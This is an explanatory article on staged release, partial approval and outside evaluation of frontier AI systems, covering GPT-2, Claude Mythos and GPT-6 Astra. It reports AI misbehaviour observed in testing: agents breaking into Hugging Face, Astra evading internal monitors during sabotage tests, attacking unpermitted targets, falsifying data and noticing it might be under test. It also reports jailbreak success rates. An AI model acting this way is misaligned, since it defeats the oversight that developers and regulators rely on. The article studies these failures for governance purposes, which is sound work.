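# Staged release and partial sign-off of frontier AI systems

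## The steps of a release and the bodies that judge them

Staged release means opening a new AI system to users in planned steps, with a decision before each step. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, usually start with their own staff, then add a small group of outside partners, and finally the public, often holding some abilities back. Outside bodies examine parts of the system along the way and sometimes sign off on one part before examining the rest.

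Suppose a regulator has cleared a new model for thirty banks and power companies, which will use it to look for flaws in their own software. Four months later, the developer asks to release the same model to everyone. The regulator has formally decided nothing about public release, but it has already accepted some of the developer's evidence, and thirty firms have built the model into their work. Whether it is still free to refuse depends a good deal on what exactly it cleared, and at what point in the model's life.

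### From training to later updates

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, long before any partner sees the model, the company trains and tests it inside sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with no live internet access.

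During training, the developer alone decides whether to continue. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI took these steps after its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI describes that as something to build towards.

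The next step is internal deployment, in which the company's employees use the model for practical work. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on OpenAI's scheme, explains that the risks change here because staff can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's chat channels, code and infrastructure. The developer still makes the decision. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may review the decision, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI's legal-compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the models it has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

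Outside testing overlaps with all of this, and some of the testers are private. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal material such as checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the limits on what these evaluators may disclose. They assess and publish, and the developer then decides what to do about the results.

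Other testers work for governments. The US government's tester is a small division of the Commerce Department, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking ability of advanced models. In September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*). Because the tests are voluntary, the developer still decides, at least formally, whether to release a model.

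At the partner stage, called trusted access, the developer, sometimes together with a government, chooses who gets access and which safeguards to relax for them. The imagined regulator has cleared this step.

The next step is release to the public. Under the safety policy OpenAI updated in 2025, its Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The group judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership, which decides whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A regulator has a decision to make at this or any earlier step only if a law or some settled arrangement gives it one.

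Developers keep training models and connecting them to new tools after release, so the system the public uses a year later may differ from the one that was examined. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and it must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. Here too, the developer is the first to judge whether either has happened.

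### One model, two systems

A second difficulty is distinguishing a model from a system. Strictly, a model is the trained network, identified by its weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training. Users always interact with a system, which is the model together with its safeguards, tools and terms of use.

The developer Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share "identical model weights", according to its *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Anyone may use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those blocks. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also used the same underlying network, but Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Axios' *Anthropic releases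 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Two people could type the same question and get answers of very different quality solely because their terms of access differed.

A third system, Claude Security, also runs on the Mythos 5.1 weights. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review, and it is open to every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan. If a regulator "approved the model", it would be unclear which of the three systems it had approved. Results about raw ability carry over fairly well between the systems because they share the same weights, but results about a filter apply only where that filter is running.

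This boundary is supposed to be drawn before any testing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, put this step in the planning stage of ordinary risk management, alongside defining the intended use and operating conditions. They explain that it is hard for frontier AI because what a system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they attach and what other systems it feeds into, and because methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature.

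### Tests, system cards and safety policies

Evaluators test both capabilities and safeguards. A capability test measures what the model can do when no safeguards restrict it. It may compare the model's score on a task with that of human specialists, or it may measure uplift, the help a person gets from the model beyond what that person already knows. A safeguard test measures whether the safeguards work, for instance by paying skilled people to try to get forbidden answers from the model. It should also count the harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake.

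DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, measures both capability and safeguards. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of them correctly. As for safeguards, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

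The two kinds of test interfere with each other. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test of what it knows about them, so the score will understate the danger. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1, and for several biological tests it used scores from an earlier "helpful-only" checkpoint, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse. This is a sensible remedy, and Anthropic considers the earlier version representative, but it means some of the evidence about the released model comes from a different one.

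Results like these go into a system card, which the developer publishes alongside a release. It describes what the model can do, what safeguards surround it, how the developer tested both and why it decided to release. The Fable and Mythos card runs to more than 200 pages and identifies which of the two configurations each test used, though it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and "no safeguards" in another. Anthropic did most of the testing itself. Outside evaluators also tested various versions, and their input contributed to the company's judgement of risk and to the launch decision. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report at intervals, covering all its models at once. A system card is the developer's own account and does not authorise anything. Ziosi and colleagues describe adoption of system cards as uneven, and add that most organisations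 do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

A developer sets rules for itself in a frontier safety policy before it has any results. It usually names some dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and commits to testing for them. It also commits to protecting the weights against theft and putting safeguards in place once a model comes close to one of these capabilities, and to holding the release if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because of the model's hacking ability.

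These commitments vary in strength. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them:

| Element of the policy | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for changing the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the weights | 11 |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
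| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Three of the twelve developers had promised safeguards without stating when they would hold a model back. All twelve had kept the right to rewrite their policies, and OpenAI used that right in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but under the revised policy might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, though the developers still draft the thresholds.

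### Finding, sign-off and approval

People speak loosely of an outside body having "cleared" a model, and the word covers at least three things.

A finding is what an evaluator reports about a stated version of a model under stated conditions. A finding alone is not permission to release the model. For example, METR tested Mythos 5.1, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model poses a low risk of automating AI research. Someone could accept that finding and still oppose the release.

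In a sign-off, an outside body goes further and states that a step may go ahead. For example, a government institute might write to a developer that it sees no reason to delay the partner release. The developer may quote the letter to customers, but it could have proceeded without one.

An approval is a sign-off without which the step cannot go ahead. If the law forbids the partner release until the institute has written its letter, the letter is an approval. Even without such a law, the letter is an approval in practice if the developer has promised a government to wait for it and could not realistically break the promise. People may disagree about whether a given letter counts as an approval.

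Approvals come with different kinds of limits, which are easy to confuse because real decisions often combine them. Invented cases that show only one limit each make the kinds easier to tell apart.

*Partial approval* covers one component, version, user group or risk area and leaves the rest undecided. For example, a regulator might finish studying how hospitals would use a system and approve its release to them permanently and without conditions, before it has considered any other users.

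*Conditional approval* holds only while stated conditions are met. For example, a regulator that has examined the whole system for every kind of user, and has all the evidence it wants, might approve general release only for as long as the developer keeps a filter against weapons questions switched on.

*Provisional approval* is based on incomplete evidence, and the regulator will confirm or withdraw it when more evidence arrives. For example, the regulator approves general release, without requiring anything of the developer, halfway through its own year-long study of the system's effects.

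The approval for the thirty banks and power companies is partial because it covers nobody else. If the regulator also required them to log everything they ask the model, the approval is conditional too. If the regulator also acted before finishing its tests of the model's hacking ability, the approval is all three kinds at once, and the developer and the regulator may well remember different parts of it when they discuss the public release.

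### Three senses of "constrain"

When someone claims that the early clearance constrains the later decision, they could mean any of three quite different things.

The constraint may be logical. On this view, if the regulator has accepted that the weights are safe enough, the filters are good enough and the users are suitable, it has accepted every part of the full system and would contradict itself by refusing to approve the whole. Whether that follows depends on how the risks combine and on whether the reasons for trusting thirty firms also apply to the public.

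A statute or a court may treat a question as closed once the regulator has answered it. This legal rule, called finality, allows a settled question to be reopened only on stated grounds, such as new evidence. Under a strict version of the rule, the regulator could come to believe that its earlier answer was wrong and still have no power to act on that belief.

Circumstances may also make refusal difficult even when logic and law allow it. The developer has hired staff and signed contracts in expectation of a public launch, and a refusal may look like an admission that the first decision was a mistake. Part of the difficulty is reversal cost, which is what developers, users and the deciding body would lose if an approval already given were withdrawn. Refusing the public release takes something away from the thirty firms only if the reason for refusing, such as a newly discovered way around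 the filters, also applies to them.

A regulator can face one of these constraints without the others. It might have full legal power to refuse, and good reasons that are consistent with its earlier statements, but still give way because thirty power companies and banks now depend on the model.

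## Staged release: how it works and what each stage can show

A developer can widen a release in several ways at once, and the thirty banks and power companies in the imagined case differ from the public in most of them. They are few, the developer knows who they are, and they are allowed to ask for things that other people are not. The model also runs on computers the developer controls, where someone can switch it off. Four months of trouble-free use by these firms is good evidence about a public launch only to the extent that the launch keeps these conditions the same.

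### Ways to divide a release

Developers usually divide a release by user group, starting with staff and ending with the public. They can also divide it by ability. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but is blocked from writing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

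Dividing stages by the strength of the safeguards is more complicated, because safeguards come in layers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, the company's trusted-access programme for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work and that refuse less. On an internal set of requests about advanced attack techniques, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, while the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the general model itself still refused. A regulator told that partners have "reduced safeguards" therefore needs to ask which layer the developer reduced.

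Developers can also limit volume, by capping how much each customer may use a model or by offering it to 1% of customers before the rest. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of a million sessions will produce about ten incidents, and a launch with a billion will produce about 10,000. These limits help much less against harms that need only one success, such as someone obtaining a usable recipe for a pathogen.

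Finally, releases differ in the form of access. With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send it requests. The developer can watch for abuse, quickly tighten a filter or close an account. With downloadable weights, users run their own copies and can retrain them until they stop refusing requests.

After most of these steps, the developer can narrow access again by removing a user group, switching off an ability, restoring a filter or lowering a cap. It cannot undo what people did in the meantime, and an exploit that somebody wrote with the model may still work after the developer closes their account. Publishing the weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability a month later can issue a warning and a safer version, but anyone who wants that ability will keep the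 old one.

Even a fully reversible release can lead to irreversible harm. Staging depends on learning from small failures. But some failures, such as a biological weapon made with AI, would leave little opportunity to learn (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in a similar style. On 14 February 2019, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI described a model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million. It also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI worried that people might use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment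 and promised to discuss it publicly after six months.

OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November. The gaps gave the company and its university partners time for research. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions, and OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reports scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was small, which made the full release easier to defend. Middlebury Institute researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

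OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November. This was weak evidence of safety, because people ran GPT-2 on their own machines and OpenAI could see only what surfaced in public or in its partners' research. OpenAI also published the weights at all four steps, so if it had found strong evidence of misuse, it could have held back the next version but not withdrawn the previous one.

Many researchers objected at the time. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and obstructing reproducible science, and others suspected a publicity stunt. The delay also provided less time than the schedule suggests. In August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model, two computer science graduates from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of it, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud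 computing. The affair is still widely misremembered. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* describes it simply as a refusal to release a dangerous model, although anyone could download every version by the end of the year.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on release strategies, set out a more general theory in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API (in which customers' own programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. More open access lets more outsiders study and improve a system, leaves them less to take on trust, and makes power less concentrated in a few companies, but it also gives the developer less control over how people use the system.

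Staged release fits a little awkwardly in this list because it is a way of moving between the other levels. GPT-2 went all the way to downloadable weights. The leading American developers now usually stop their most capable models at hosted and API access, which is the main reason they can still change their minds after launch.

### Internal use as the first stage

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a model used only by its developer is already deployed, and that this kind of deployment needs governance of its own. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

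Stix and colleagues start from the fact that the most capable systems exist inside companies before anywhere else. Some may never be released, because a company that can automate its own research may gain more by keeping a system than by selling it. Staff may use these systems with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers would get. The paper concentrates on two dangers. A company might unknowingly use a scheming system, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to help build its successors. A company might also accumulate a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing.

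They also looked at other industries, particularly those that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found recurring limits on internal access and use. For AI companies, they recommend tests for scheming before internal use, rules about which staff may use a system and for what, and two internal bodies to oversee these decisions. They also recommend that companies write a system card before internal deployment, share it with selected staff and government agencies, and make joint emergency plans with governments.

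Companies try out many experimental models, and formally reviewing each one could slow down safety research and other work. Stix and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to highly advanced systems with broad abilities. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026, which included the break-in at Hugging Face, have strengthened their case. According to ITPro, these incidents arose largely in internal evaluations, not from customers using OpenAI's models. A review at public launch would come too late to prevent harm caused during internal testing.

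OpenAI has since divided internal deployment into steps. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff may use it, then a period of restricted use before it becomes more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Automated monitors watch the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools and alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI based its monitoring system for outside users on this one.

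This stage can show how a model behaves with real tools on long tasks, and whether it stays within the limits its users set. It shows much less about misuse, because few employees are trying to get the model to help them build a weapon. OpenAI also applies a lower standard to internal use than to release. The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails*, which covered the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe everywhere but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. A lower standard for internal use is reasonable when the risk is misuse by strangers, but much harder to justify when the model might break out of a test.

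### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

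Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability. In a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities before long, and wanted defenders to start on the repairs first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the work and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

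Anthropic also had to develop safeguards good enough for wider release, and it planned to try them on a forthcoming, less dangerous Opus model. The partner programme would therefore provide evidence about a powerful model limited to trusted users, and the Opus launch would provide evidence about the new safeguards on a weaker model open to anyone. Neither would test a powerful model that is open to anyone behind those safeguards, so that combination needs its own tests.

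By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in the programme. Fable 5, a model of the same class, became available to the public later in the year.

On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. It said that existing Glasswing members would move into the tier called Specialized Access. Every tier covers the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and will cover "new models moving forward", so what began as limited access to one preview model is now a standing arrangement. A regulator who had cleared the original fifty or so partners to use Mythos Preview would want to know whether the clearance extends to each new model added to the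 programme, since nobody could have tested those models when the clearance was given.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began its release of Astra on 7 August 2026 by announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for the model. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

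On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page. The benchmark results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, and the default public version has more restrictions.

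OpenAI also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that asked for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI judged that these measures reduced the risk enough for release, but warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

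The rollout started on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme. Paid ChatGPT subscribers and API developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Some subscribers were annoyed by the wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI avertit que GPT-6 Astra excelle à contourner les défenses cyber* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within hours for the disorderly launch and promised wider access soon.

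Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the business-first stage was meant to let companies address vulnerabilities. Daybreak customers got access only a few days before subscribers, which is very little time for that work. Glasswing's partners had weeks before the announcement and months after it. The gap between Daybreak customers and subscribers can have done little to protect anyone, so most of the protection must come from the restrictions on what the public version will do.

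OpenAI released the dangerous ability much more slowly than the model itself. It planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of alpha testers and later to Daybreak Blue. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a separate model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, adds that only a limited number of Daybreak Red customers got it at first. OpenAI's announcement claims that the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. OpenAI also added identity checks and requires the model to check in with the company more often during high-risk requests.

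The general product also changed quickly. On 29 September, less than four weeks after launch, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A sign-off based on people typing questions into ChatGPT might not cover these agents.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the thirty firms in the imagined case run a million sessions and nobody finds an incident. The developer will probably present this as overwhelming evidence for a public release.

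The calculation starts by assuming that every session has the same independent probability *p* of causing an incident. The chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

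A million clean sessions therefore put the upper bound at three incidents per million sessions. If the public ran a billion sessions, that rate would mean about 3,000 incidents. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the partner stage has not shown that it is.

| Clean partner sessions | Upper bound on the incident rate | Incidents at that rate in a billion public sessions |
|---|---|---|
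| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The partners would have to run three times as many sessions as the public to bring the expected number of incidents down to one. No partner stage can do this, so for rare and severe harms the case for release has to rest on something besides the partners' incident-free record.

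The bound also depends on generous assumptions, including that somebody notices every incident. If the monitors catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. This is a practical concern with Astra because OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

Another assumption is that the sessions are independent. Thirty firms may each run the same few tasks thousands of times, and whether anything goes wrong may depend mostly on how a firm has connected the model to its computers. In that case the regulator has closer to thirty observations than a million. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of firms with a dangerous setup.

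The most serious problem is that the public includes people whom the partner stage deliberately kept out. Let *h* be the share of public sessions that come from attackers, *a* the rate at which those sessions cause an incident, and *r* the rate for everyone else. The public incident rate is then

(1 − *h*)*r* + *ha*

At best, the partner stage measures only *r*. Suppose ordinary users never cause an incident, but one public session in 10,000 is hostile and one hostile session in ten succeeds. A billion sessions would then produce 10,000 incidents, more than three times the supposed upper bound. Another year of the partner stage would not help, because it includes no attackers and *a* could still be anything between zero and one.

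Evidence about *a* has to come from people who attack the system on purpose. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is such evidence, and it means that 8.5% of those jailbreaks got past the model's own refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This shows why the model passes one of OpenAI's tests only if it withstands every attempt in a series. The 59% figure is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and the public version has further filters behind the model.

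The partners' million sessions also leave untested any filter that the developer has switched off for them.

Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the card to acknowledge that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Arguments over who goes first

The main argument for staging is that limited use teaches developers things their tests did not. OpenAI's internal use of Astra shaped the safeguards on the public version, and the Cornell survey gave the company some idea of how much more convincing the full GPT-2 would be. Critics can reply that the same process produces false reassurance. Someone who hears "a million sessions without an incident" and does not calculate the remaining risk will assume that the system is safe. The developer can make this mistake less likely by stating which users, safeguards and tasks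 the stage covered, and by testing attacks on the intended public system while the stage is running. These steps seem to answer the objection adequately for misuse, provided that the tests finish before the launch date becomes hard to change.

Staging can also give defenders time. In Glasswing's first two months, they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, who had no part in the launch, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). But developers still have to write a patch for each flaw and users have to install it. Until they do, a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers who steal it. Anthropic withheld the details of many flaws until a fix was ready. The benefit is real, but the number of flaws found overstates it. A better measure is how many had been repaired by the time attackers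 had a comparable model.

Staged release gives some defenders time to prepare before others. A small hospital or a town's water company may run software as vulnerable as a large bank's, with fewer people to look after it. Many defenders have also run into high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

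Developers can answer that much software is shared. A fix to the Linux kernel protects both the hospital and the bank once they install it. Anthropic gave access and money to open-source maintainers, and OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals now take part in Daybreak. This answer works well for widely used software but poorly for the hospital's own custom system, which no partner has reason to examine.

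A separate complaint is that Anthropic favoured some customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners in Glasswing, and they also offered Mythos Preview to participants through their own cloud services. JPMorganChase got early help in securing its systems, and a rival bank outside the programme might reasonably ask why it had not. In Anthropic's defence, it makes sense to start with companies whose software almost everyone uses, and any short list of such companies will include some of its business partners. The claim that safety alone drove the selection would be easier to believe if Anthropic published its criteria and somebody else applied them. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this work. Anthropic still runs the programme it launched in October, but security teams can apply for access to it, which is fairer than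 selection by invitation.

The last advantage of staging is that the release is easy to reverse. With fifty known organisations on a hosted service, a developer who finds a serious problem can close access the same day and phone them all. Withdrawal becomes harder as partners build the model into their routine work, and Glasswing grew to about four times its original size in eight weeks. To keep this advantage, a regulator would have to ask for limits on that growth at the start, for example by requiring partners to keep their previous security tools running until the trial is over.

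## External evaluators: what their findings cover

The regulator in the imagined case will probably do little testing itself. It will read reports from outside evaluators, some written months before the developer asked for a public launch, and decide how far each one still applies. A finding applies to one version of a model, with certain safeguards on or off, in one area of risk. It also depends on how much the evaluators could see, how long they had, and when they did the work.

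### Version, safeguards and risk area

Developers often give outside evaluators a model before they finish training it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of answers from AI companies about their safety practices, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. With both, evaluators can do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the version that customers will get. If they see only the early one, they have to take the developer's word that later training changed nothing important. Later training can make a model more skilled or teach it to refuse requests, so early results may understate or overstate what the final version will do.

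Safeguards can change a test result enormously, so a report that a model "succeeded in 30% of attempts" is nearly useless unless the reader knows whether they were on. The result of a test without filters applies fairly directly to the thirty firms if the developer has removed the filters for them, but it overstates what a member of the public could do with the filtered version, unless somebody finds a way around them.

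Results from one risk area are also weak evidence about another. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research inside a simulated company and found no instance of it. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, however, the same model went after targets it had no permission to attack. Someone who read only the sabotage result would get the wrong impression of Astra. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in at least four areas (long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking), and a good result in one cannot make up for a missing test in another.

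### Access and testing time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may let evaluators train it further on their own data. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and alter the whole network.

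Evaluators often get only black-box access, which has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Deeper access can reveal dangerous abilities that questioning the model misses. Evaluators also need information about the model, including what went into its training, how its filters work and what the developer's own tests found, but sometimes they get very little. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI gave METR a useful assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not check this.

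Apollo Research's test of Astra shows how access to a model's chain of thought can change what evaluators conclude from its behaviour. OpenAI gave Apollo three days with a near-final version, including two days on which Apollo could read the chain of thought. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a far lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. However, Astra's chain of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test, in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness of possible testing and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

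Testing time before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Evaluators with no early access can test only the commercial product. Its safeguards hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough results. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

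Testing time matters most when the behaviour is rare. In one set of AISI's simulations, Astra broke the rules in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. At that rate, an evaluator with time for only 100 runs would have a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of seeing no violation, in which case it could honestly report that the model had stayed within its limits.

Difficult tasks also take a long time. In a hacking test that AISI reported in December, Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator with three days could start many such runs at once but would have hardly any time to learn from them and try again. AISI has also found that agents' measured capability changes when evaluators let them use more computing power. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluators ran out of time or money.

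Longer testing has a drawback besides delay. The developer may keep training the model while the evaluators work, so after 20 business days the evaluators' findings may describe a version that will never be released. One remedy is to agree in advance on a short set of tests to repeat on the final version. These would catch known problems that had become worse but could easily miss new ones.

Deeper access also creates security risks, because someone who knows how a model's filters work could leak that knowledge. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as on-site review and accounts that expire automatically.

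### The UK institute's test of Astra

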